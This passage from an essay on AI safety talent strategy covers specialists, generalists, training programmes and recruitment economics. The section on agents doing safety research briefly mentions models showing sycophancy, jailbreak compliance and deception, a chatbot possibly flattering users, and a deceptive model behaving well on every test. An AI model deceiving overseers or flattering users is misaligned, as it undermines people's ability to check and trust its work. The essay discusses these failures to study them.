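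Teodoridis and colleagues also caution that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field. The Soviet results added to existing mathematics, but a new kind of AI system could make years of work on the old kind irrelevant. The finding probably applies to safety research that builds steadily on earlier results, and less well to research that depends on the details of current models.

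### When more specialists arrive

The Soviet collapse also increased the number of specialists in the West. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied what happened to the Americans already working there.

Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans who worked on integral equations gained many rivals, while statisticians gained hardly any. Almost nobody had expected the collapse, so neither group had chosen its subject with this in mind. That makes comparing them much more informative than comparing people who chose crowded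 fields with people who chose uncrowded ones.

Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. They were less likely to write a highly influential paper, and the weaker ones were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. A 2012 summary of the study by the NBER, an American economics research organisation, attributes the job moves to competition for a relatively fixed number of research posts. It also points to more competition for journal space.

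Suppose a Soviet émigré mathematician who will write 30 papers takes a post from an American who would have written 25, and the American leaves research. Mathematics gains 5 papers, although the émigré appears to have contributed 30. The émigrés' arrival also affected students. Those they supervised did better over their careers than others at the same institution, but students of Americans whose research resembled Soviet work lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

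The two studies of the collapse are compatible because they made different comparisons. One compared specialists with generalists around the world and found that specialists in the affected branches did relatively well. The other compared Americans who had many new rivals with Americans who had few, and found that Americans in the affected subjects suffered. A specialist can gain from new knowledge and lose from new competitors at the same time. Borjas and Doran found that the effects differed between countries, partly depending on how many émigrés each received.

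Crowding may be weaker in AI safety, where donors can pay for new posts and people can found new organisations. But supervisors' time and readers' attention are nearly fixed in the short run, and many research fellows are entering the field relative to the number of researchers already there. Long training wouldn't protect the fellows from diminishing returns if most of them chose the same few subjects.

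A community with shared aims should judge the harm from competition for posts differently. An American mathematician who lost a post to a better mathematician lost a career, regardless of the effect on mathematics. Somebody who mainly wants AI to go well might accept being replaced, and might even look for a less crowded subject. How much crowding matters then depends on how easily specialists can change subjects.

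### The price of changing direction

Scientists apparently can't switch topics easily. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered funding for research on particular topics. He estimated that it takes a substantial amount of money to change the direction of a scientist's work even slightly.

A 2018 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The elasticity of science*, quotes the abstract of an earlier draft of Myers's paper. In that draft, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year (implying a usual amount of about $330,000). The abstract of the published paper gives no dollar figure, so the estimate may have changed in revision.

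The extra money pays for research as well as persuading the scientist. The draft found that directed research had about the same costs and benefits as undirected research. The published version suggests that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the additional cost.

At the draft's price, a donor would pay $3 million more than usual for three years of an established scientist's work on a slightly different topic. By coincidence, leaders in 2018 said they would need the same amount to make up for losing a typical senior hire for three years. Moving a virologist or a physicist into AI safety is a much bigger change than any that Myers priced. The option of hiring from outside therefore limits the value of a scientist already in the field less than it limits the value of a tax lawyer.

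Someone who already worries about AI would presumably need less incentive to change direction. Part of the incentive scientists need may compensate them for working on something they find less interesting. Shared aims could reduce that part a lot, but not the time it takes to read a new literature or learn new methods. People who share those aims should therefore still need some incentive, though a smaller one, and people early in their careers should need the least because they have less to give up.

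Because it is harder for specialists to switch fields, a surplus of them may also last longer than a surplus of generalists. An idle ticket seller can start painting a carriage the same day, but an expert on integral equations facing too many rivals can't start doing first-rate statistics within a month.

### Longer training and bigger teams

Retraining may become harder over time. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower field. Either choice reduces what one person can achieve alone, so they rely more on teams.

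Suppose it takes four years to learn what a certain kind of invention requires, and this body of knowledge grows by 2% a year. Thirty-five years later, it takes eight years to learn. A student who still wants to start work after four years can learn only half of it and will need a partner who knows the rest.

Jones derived six predictions from this model, tested them on data about individual inventors, and found evidence consistent with all six. The model could also explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Soviet collapse, because many things changed over the same period. Cheaper travel and communication could have made teams larger, and employers may have come to expect longer degrees for reasons unrelated to how much there is to know.

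The burden should be lighter in a young field. AI safety has a much smaller literature than chemistry, and a newcomer with the right background can reach its open questions quickly. But much of that background comes from older subjects, such as statistics, computer security and law, which have a lot to learn themselves. As the AI safety literature grows, a fellowship of a few months will probably take people less far than it does now.

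Narrower experts need more colleagues, and larger teams have the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy described, so Jones's argument doesn't favour specialists over people who run things. Narrow specialisation is also harder to manage in a small community than in a large profession. If 100 researchers work in five specialties, each specialty has 20 people on average. If the growth of knowledge splits those five specialties into 25, the average falls to four, and one resignation can leave a team without a skill it needs.

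### A day's work with a chatbot

The burden would be lighter if people could get much of the knowledge from a machine instead of learning it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household and personal care products.

Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who wrote them or under which conditions.

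| Condition | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made little difference to average quality, but seemed to make an outstanding proposal more likely. In the last column, only the figure for pairs with AI clearly differs from that for people working alone without it.

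AI also seems to have supplied some of the missing colleague's expertise. When staff worked alone without AI, technical staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who didn't often develop products performed relatively poorly on their own, but with AI they matched teams that included someone who regularly did.

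Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Those who had AI were worse at judging their own ideas, picking the best one about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have flattered people, or that people may have thought less deeply about ideas they hadn't fully worked out themselves. The chosen idea was still better on average with AI, because AI raised the quality of all five.

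The participants had spent an average of 10 to 12 years at the company, so the experiment shows that AI can give an experienced person some of a neighbouring expert's knowledge. A new graduate might gain less, or might be unable to tell when the AI was wrong. The task lasted one day and stopped at early proposals, and most people worked with colleagues they hardly knew. Procter & Gamble had given money to the Harvard institute involved and had once employed one of the researchers as a consultant. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the gain in quality is probably larger now. It is less clear whether people have become better at choosing among AI's ideas.

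For AI safety, the result probably applies best to skills that a community needs only occasionally, such as tax law and patent law in the earlier examples. In the earlier calculation for such a skill, the third person to train did no better than if they had stayed a generalist. If AI can do as much as two such specialists, the first human to train is in effect the third specialist and gains nothing by training. The community would still need somebody to judge the AI's answers when a mistake would be serious.

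### Agents that run safety experiments

Three studies from 2026 test whether AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, could do much of a trained AI safety researcher's job. All three came at least partly from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, so research fellows are helping to automate the kind of work that fellowships train people to do.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that corrects safety failures in language models with little human help. These failures include sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules.

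In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the unsolved problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. They did better than human researchers, according to the paper, which suggests that automating this kind of research is already practical. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also describe progress in the field as "bottlenecked by human researchers", because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

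In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents designed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving its general abilities. Their strongest methods significantly reduced the failures. The best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

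A researcher's job includes deciding which failure matters, noticing when a test no longer measures it, and abandoning a line of work. An agent that produces a better method for a test someone else chose has done only part of that job, though it may be a large part of an iterator's job.

Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations only approximate how a model might misbehave in the real world. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic called the results "early positive signals". It sells the kind of models the agents are built on, so it has an interest in showing what they can do, but it can also observe the work unusually closely.

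These results come from AI safety research itself, unlike the studies of mathematicians, so they clearly apply to some work in the field. It is unclear how far they extend beyond problems that a computer can score.

### Which work AI might take over first

Some safety research suits automation well because an agent can run an experiment, read a score and adjust its method many times before a person has finished the first attempt. Running an organisation provides few such scores. A director who dismisses an employee may not know for a year whether the decision was right, and she can't repeat it many times to find out. Donors, staff and regulators also want a person they can trust and hold responsible. AI might therefore take over much of safety research before it takes over much organisational work, which would be a reason to train as an operator.

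The formula for complements shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a field has 25 researchers and 25 operators, so that one more of either adds 0.5. If AI agents then do the work of another 75 researchers, one more operator adds 1 and one more human researcher adds 0.25. An additional operator is now four times as valuable as an additional researcher, even though the skills of both are unchanged.

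This assumes that agents need as much management as people do. Agents don't need visas, payroll or help resolving disputes, and a manager who supervised fifty iterators may have nobody left to supervise. AI can also help with drafting, scheduling and bookkeeping, which make up much of organisational work. The Procter & Gamble experiment showed that AI can improve proposals in commercial work, so its benefits extend beyond laboratories. The Anthropic studies measured how well agents do research. Establishing whether research or organisational work will be automated first would require comparable tests of how well agents run a charity.

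Researchers may also remain scarce because somebody has to check what the agents produce. Suppose a field without agents produces five promising results a week, and an expert needs two working days to check each one. Checking them all takes two experts working full time. If agents raise output to 100 results a week, the field could use 40.

The argument weakens if AI also speeds up checking. If AI cut the checking time per result to half a day, ten experts could do the work of 40. But in the Procter & Gamble study, people with AI were worse at recognising their own best ideas, which is some reason to doubt that judgement improves automatically. Checking safety research is also harder than judging a proposal for a new razor, because a deceptive model might behave well on every available test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its April announcement of the weak-to-strong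 study, raises the question of how to align models smarter than people. Human experts may eventually be unable to check such models' work unaided, however long they have trained.

For now, the case for experts applies to people who can tell a real result from a misleading one. Employers who expected hiring standards to rise described the same kind of people to MATS. The case applies much less to a student whose main skill will be running standard experiments.

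The student also has to consider whether AI will have made the skill worthless by the time she finishes training. In the earlier example, training for five years was worth 7 times as much as staying a generalist, or about 1.2 times after allowing for how soon leaders wanted people. Using the first figure, training is still worthwhile unless the chance of this is above 86%, but using the second, a chance of about one in six would cancel the advantage. Both calculations assume that generalist work keeps its value. If AI is equally likely to make that worthless, the risk doesn't favor either choice.

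## What communities can do about it

A student considering six years of training has to guess which skills will be in demand at the end of it. Organisations that recruit, train and fund people make the same guess about hundreds of careers, but they can spread the risk across them. They have five main strategies, each suited to a different shortage.

| Strategy | Shortage it assumes | Delay | Main risk |
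|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit promising young people broadly | Able, willing people of any kind | Months for junior work, many years for specialists | More of the people the community already has |
| Reach established professionals | Experience or a rare skill | About a year | They leave good jobs and nobody hires them |
| Train members inside the community | Practice, in people who already have context | Months, if there are enough mentors | Training for jobs that don't exist |
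| Send members elsewhere to gain experience | Mentors | Two to six years | They don't come back |
| Pay market rates for outsiders | None, since the skill exists at a higher price | Weeks or months | They don't understand the aims, or don't share them |

### Recruiting young people broadly

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team tries to bring more talented people into work on global catastrophic risks, and it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2026, the foundation committed $50 million over two years to Kairos. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and aims to have 18 by the end of the year.

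Asya Bergal, who works on the team, justifies this spending by arguing that someone who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into the field for life will usually achieve more than she would by spending it on direct work. This holds only if careers are fairly easy to influence, so the team asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced theirs. In 2023, 60% of them said that one of their top four influences was a programme or organisation the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

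The survey is decent evidence that these programmes reached many of the people who stayed. It doesn't count the people the programmes bored or put off, and some of those who credited a student group would have joined by another route. The multiplier also depends on whether the recruit is a generalist or a specialist. In the earlier example of 99 generalists and 4 specialists, ten new generalists add about 9.5 in total, while one new specialist adds 18.

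Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and it believes it made the difference for many of them. The leaders surveyed in 2024 valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 on average, so the $50 million grant would have to produce about 184 junior hires that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But the same leaders valued a junior recruit's lifetime contribution at about $2 million, and by that measure 25 hires would be enough. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the grant is good value.

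Kairos also now estimates that the best young people take five to nine months to become useful, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new figure covers only the most promising participants, such as the top tenth in SPAR, its research training programme. Kairos thinks the main cause is urgency, which leads some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Students who drop out start work sooner but give up some of the training that would have made them specialists. The new estimate is good news for anyone who needs junior staff, but it has little bearing on skills that take years to learn.

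Interest from newcomers is high. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Kairos reports that many of the extra applications are weak, though the number of strong ones has also risen. Readers of its announcement worried more about Kairos itself. One thought it was starting too many things at once, and another warned that organisations that grow this fast often have to fire people afterwards.

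Some recruits will also end up making AI more powerful. In a discussion of Bergal's case, one person imagined a world with 10,000 researchers working on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme sent 500 people to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS said that about eight of its alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. One of Kairos's readers raised a better objection, that safety work may be a complement to capabilities work. If AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine other researchers, and safety researchers are the scarce ones, training more of them could speed up the companies.

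### The people whom outreach puts off

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking (2022) argued that student groups were driving away the people effective altruism lacked. One of Hawking's friends raised objections at the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him, didn't answer his objections, and built the next sessions on the claims he had disputed. Another friend took up one of 80,000 Hours' recommended careers but stayed out of the movement because it seemed to demand total commitment. Hawking also disliked organisers reading from scripts and logging their conversations with students in a database.

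Hawking imagined two students, Alice and Bob. Alice has heard many clever arguments from communists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and wants to test the case for effective altruism before she changes her life. Bob arrives at university without much direction and is happy to find a purpose and a group of friends. An organiser whose funders count "highly engaged" members will spend time with Bob rather than Alice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

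Students like Alice may be the ones with a deep interest of their own, who are likely to become specialists. Hawking's list of people at risk was wider and included policy experts, managers, founders and anyone good at setting priorities. A community organiser agreed in a comment. She had found it easy to advise people who liked well-defined technical problems, because somebody could point them to a doctorate or a job. People who preferred messy problems tended to stay sceptical for longer, and she had no obvious path to offer them.

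Hawking called parts of this model speculative, and the evidence comes from a handful of friends. Better evidence would be hard to collect because people who walk out of a talk rarely explain why. The worry has lasted, though. hbesceli (2026) argued in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that the Centre for Effective Altruism's focus on growth was helping to make the movement more ideological and less interested in the truth.

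Hawking eventually joined because of conversations with older members who reasoned well and didn't try to convert anyone. This suggests that sceptical specialists are more likely to listen to someone who knows the work than to an enthusiastic second-year student with a prepared pitch.

### What recruiters need to know

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruists were wrong to divide themselves into people who do direct work and people who build the community. Recruiters who don't understand the work can't tell whom it needs, and he thought this could make some recruitment harmful. He suggested that recruiters spend at least 20% of their time, such as ten weeks a year or one year in five, on the details of what direct work needs. That time could include doing some of the work themselves. He admitted that the 20% was a guess, but he would be very sceptical of 2% or 80%.

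Claire Zabel, who made community-building grants at Open Philanthropy, partly disagreed. Early in the job she gained a lot from studying the causes closely, but later, news about research directions in AI safety almost never changed her decisions. She also spent years on a detailed strategy for biosecurity, and found that her own views helped her little more than asking trusted experts every six months would have. Safety researchers had for years described the recruits they wanted in much the same way, as very clever, hardworking people with a gift for a subject like mathematics.

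Someone who had run a team at 80,000 Hours objected that side projects take too much time. Staff there had only 30–60% of their time free for their top priority, so a side project that took 20% of their time would use between a third and two-thirds of that. He would rather people spent a few years on direct work early in their careers, but he wasn't sure that employers should favour applicants who had done so much over people with skills in marketing, writing or operations.

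Zabel's answer is convincing if a recruiter keeps looking for the same kind of person. But she asked researchers about other researchers, and the demand for managers and operators has changed a good deal since then. Cotton-Barratt replied that a deeper understanding might help with the harder question of what kind of person could start a good new safety team. A recruiter who looks only for mathematical talent will probably miss some of those people.

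### Reaching people who already have the skill

Several new programmes are aimed at professionals. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes two of them. Lateral Workshop planned to bring experienced people in fields such as law, government and cybersecurity to Berkeley for three days in September 2026, offering introductions to employers and information about career-change grants. The Longitude DC Intensive was designed to give 15 technical AI safety people eight days in Washington to explore policy careers.

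Workshops like these cost relatively little, because another employer or a university has already paid for most of the participants' years of training. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety to start working on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people, and now plans some for mid-career professionals. But most of the professionals interviewed in 2026 were already motivated and couldn't get past the hiring process. Unless employers change how they screen applicants, workshops will mainly increase the number of people applying.

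The professionals also bear most of the risk. One commenter on Bergal's case proposed insurance, in which a funder would promise chosen people $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years if they tried to start a field-building project, failed and couldn't find another decent job. One person could claim at most $300,000, but the commenter expected most claims to last a few months. If one person in five claimed the full rate for six months, the insurance would cost $6,000 per person covered.

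Another reader, who had met dozens of people who felt pressured to work on AI, asked why someone with a decade's experience of public health or feeding the homeless should do so. Someone replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risks. Both can be right, because the answer depends on whether the person's existing skills are useful in AI work, and two successes don't show how often they are.

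### Training for a job that exists

The Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, is the clearest attempt to train generalists inside the community. Its first cohort brought 27 people to Berkeley in summer 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. The stipends alone come to about $486,000 for three months, which is modest if most residents fill posts that would otherwise stay empty.

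The residents' projects resemble the work operators do. Matt Handzel recruited staff for a new organisation as its founder's chief of staff. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and began piloting workshops for them. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a database that lets organisations share information about applicants who consent. Others organised a weekend to introduce 40 of the world's best debaters to AI safety. Lateral Workshop and the Longitude programme were also residents' projects, so money spent on training generalists paid for some outreach to specialists.

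It is too early to say whether the residency filled the gap it was meant to. Its founders hoped to place most residents who wanted a job within 12 months of the programme's end, which gives them until August 2027. Kairos called the first cohort successful when it advertised for someone to run the next one, but gave no placement figures. The cohort was probably easier to place than newcomers in general. One of the organisers said in a comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that their outreach had focused intensely on people who already ran effective altruism and AI safety groups.

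Similar programmes followed quickly. Gen Stream gives about 15 junior generalists one week of practical work in London. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists a new generalist category within SPAR, with more than a dozen projects. MATS has started a track for founders and field-builders. If these programmes work, the shortage of junior operators should ease within a year or two, as the operations shortage of 2018 did.

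Joey Savoie, who founded Charity Science, which worked on global poverty, described a narrower kind of training. His organisation offered internships that prepared people for a specific later job. He complained that community-builders counted event attendees and donation pledges, when he needed a few excellent people, mostly for senior posts. An internship tied to a job avoids the risk of training people for posts that nobody will fund, and it lets the employer see the intern's work before hiring her. However, an employer with one vacancy can train only one or two people for it. Internships are also too short to give people the experience that senior posts require, so they suit junior jobs better than the senior ones Savoie found hardest to fill.

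MATS, by contrast, has moved towards longer training. Its new Residency supports researchers for 6 to 24 months because some of the problems they work on take years of concentrated effort. It pays $155,000–$285,000 a year, depending on experience and location. At the middle of that range, paying one person for two years costs $440,000, nearly as much as the Generator Residency's stipends for all 27 participants.

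### Learning elsewhere, or hiring from elsewhere

Building skills outside effective altruism, as Ngo advises, is the cheapest strategy for the community, because another employer pays the salary and provides the mentor. Some programmes make this easier, such as the Washington placements through Horizon and TechCongress that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes in its ladder of the field's training schemes.

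Nobody seems to have counted how many of the members who leave come back. Suppose ten people leave for five years, four return, and each returner is worth three times as much as before. The community has lost 50 person-years of work and now has the equivalent of 12 people instead of ten, so it needs another 25 years to make up the loss. If six return, it needs a little over six years. This calculation gives no value to the work of people who stay away, but someone in a ministry can do useful work and still take the community's calls, and for policy jobs that may be the goal.

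Paying outsiders a market salary is the fastest strategy when the skill exists elsewhere. Savoie believed it wouldn't help him, saying he had tried salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 and higher pay hadn't attracted more of the people he wanted. Questioning revealed that his advertisements generally gave no figure and that he often asked candidates late in the process what they needed. Readers pointed out that people who assumed the pay was low would never have applied. One researcher at Oxford said he wouldn't have taken his own job at $20,000. Savoie then considered advertising his next senior post at $50,000–100,000, and predicted more applicants but the same number worth hiring, between none and two. The advertisement would have been a cheap and informative test of that prediction.

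Some organisations now pay much more. Kairos offers base salaries of $105,000–145,000 for generalist roles and $140,000–195,000 for senior ones, with up to $270,000 for senior staff in the San Francisco area. If employers still can't fill posts at these rates, they probably lack something that money can't buy quickly, such as context or trust.

In a few jobs, a person's salary is small compared with the effect of their decisions. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Someone who made that money go 1% further would add $300,000 in value. Employers should therefore pay whatever a good grantmaker costs, but they should also worry more about hiring someone with bad judgement, who could waste as much just as easily.

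### Ten students or two professionals

Suppose a community has 100 units of effort to spend. It can spend 10 on each of ten students, who will become specialists after six years if they don't drop out. Or it can spend 50 on each of two mid-career specialists, who start work after one year. Every working specialist produces 1 point a year. If a share d of the students drops out and only the next T years matter, the totals are

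students: 10(1 − d)(T − 6)

professionals: 2(T − 1)

as long as T is at least six years. The table shows the totals for different horizons and drop-out rates.

| Years that matter | Two professionals | Students, 40% drop out | Students, 60% drop out | Students, 70% drop out | Students, 80% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 28 | 54 | 36 | 27 | 18 |
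| 20 | 38 | 84 | 56 | 42 | 28 |
| Students overtake after | – | 8.5 years | 11 years | 16 years | Never |

Someone who expects the next five years to decide how AI turns out should choose the professionals, however loyal the students are. Someone with a 20-year horizon should choose the students unless nearly three-quarters of them drop out. Between about eight and sixteen years, the ranking depends on the drop-out rate, which few programmes have measured well. ("Never" assumes that the professionals don't retire. If they stop after 20 years' work, the two remaining students overtake them in year 26.)

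The resources needed to recruit a professional matter as much as either of these. If recruiting one takes 25 units instead of 50, the community gets four professionals instead of two. At a 40% drop-out rate, the students then need 16 years to overtake them instead of 8.5, and at 60% they never do. The results are the same if the community recruits only two professionals but each is worth twice as much as a newly trained specialist, which is plausible for someone with 15 years' experience. But if one of the two never finds an employer, students with a 60% drop-out rate overtake the other in under eight years.

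Progress in AI could work like a higher drop-out rate. One commenter on Bergal's case guessed that about half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. If half of the students who finished never caught up, a 40% drop-out rate would in effect become 70%, and the students would need 16 years. A professional whose value lies in research would face the same threat, so AI progress favours a former civil servant more than a former physicist.

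Leaders' impatience also favors the two professionals over the ten students. Their 2018 answers implied that someone who arrives five years later must be worth about 5.7 times as much. At that rate, even if all ten students finished, they would be worth only about 1.8 professionals today. But a community that always applied that rate would never choose to train people over many years.

### One group for several causes

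The comparison assumes that all recruits go to one field, but a university effective altruism group serves several. In *Cause-Generality Is Hard If Some Causes Have Higher ROI*, Ben West observed that an extra worker is worth more in some causes than in others, even if the causes matter equally. One cause may have plenty of money and few people, while another may gain little from a randomly chosen undergraduate.

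West concluded that community-builders face a trilemma. They can spend a lot on every cause, which is too much for the causes that need recruits least. They can spend little on every cause, which is too little for those that need recruits most. Or they can treat people differently by cause, such as with different ticket prices or entry standards for the same conference. Community-builders would then be honest about where people are needed, and some people might donate instead. But applicants would be tempted to lie about their interests. And if a conference admitted the top 5% of animal advocates and the top 30% of AI safety workers, the rejected advocates would have good reason to be bitter.

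West guessed that $100 spent on a general group produces 30–90% as many workers for a given cause as $100 spent on a group for that cause alone. Suppose three causes each have $100 and a general group is 40% as effective for each. Separate groups would give each cause 100 units of recruits, while a joint group with $300 would give each 120. With three equal funders, each cause gets more recruits from a joint group as long as that group is more than a third as effective as a dedicated one. But at 40%, a cause that provides most of the money would get more recruits from its own group. AI safety was roughly in that position when, by West's account, it subsidised the other causes.

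Commenters thought general groups might also attract better people. One compared them to a careers fair at a top university, where a company meets fewer trained specialists than it would at a technical college but more people who could learn to lead. If the analogy holds, communities could use general groups to find future founders and managers, and specialist groups to find future scientists. A group that pays for career coaching could also give more of it to students who already have an unusual skill, which would depart slightly from treating causes equally.

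### Keeping some people flexible

All these strategies depend on forecasts, and forecasts about AI quickly go out of date. The director of 80,000 Hours' web programme argued in a memo that efforts to make AI go well are more like a start-up testing prototypes than a factory, so they need people who can change course without being told. Some problems, such as the use of AI to seize political power, had become prominent only recently. She accepted that parts of the field, such as the governance of AI chips, now had clearer plans, and those parts can make better use of people who train for a particular job.

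She wanted to spread the habits of thought that effective altruism teaches, because they help people reason about unfamiliar questions. A commenter on the memo doubted that teaching the concepts did much, and thought the material mostly attracted people who already thought this way and put them in touch with each other. If so, a community gets its flexible members more from recruitment than from training, and should spend its training budget on skills that take longer to learn.

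Flexible people also need an employer who leaves them time to take on new work. Kairos had concentrated on a few large programmes, which it now calls a mistake. While running the Generator Residency, it noticed many worthwhile opportunities that were short-lived and that no other organisation was an obvious fit for. It is now hiring a special projects team with a large budget and a broad brief. Such a team has to stay partly idle so that it can take up new opportunities, which is hard to justify to a funder who wants regular accounts of what staff have done.

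The team of generalists can be small, but it needs specialists to consult. If a ministry suddenly asks for advice on restricting chip exports, a good generalist can arrange a briefing within a week, but only if she can call someone who has spent years studying the subject.
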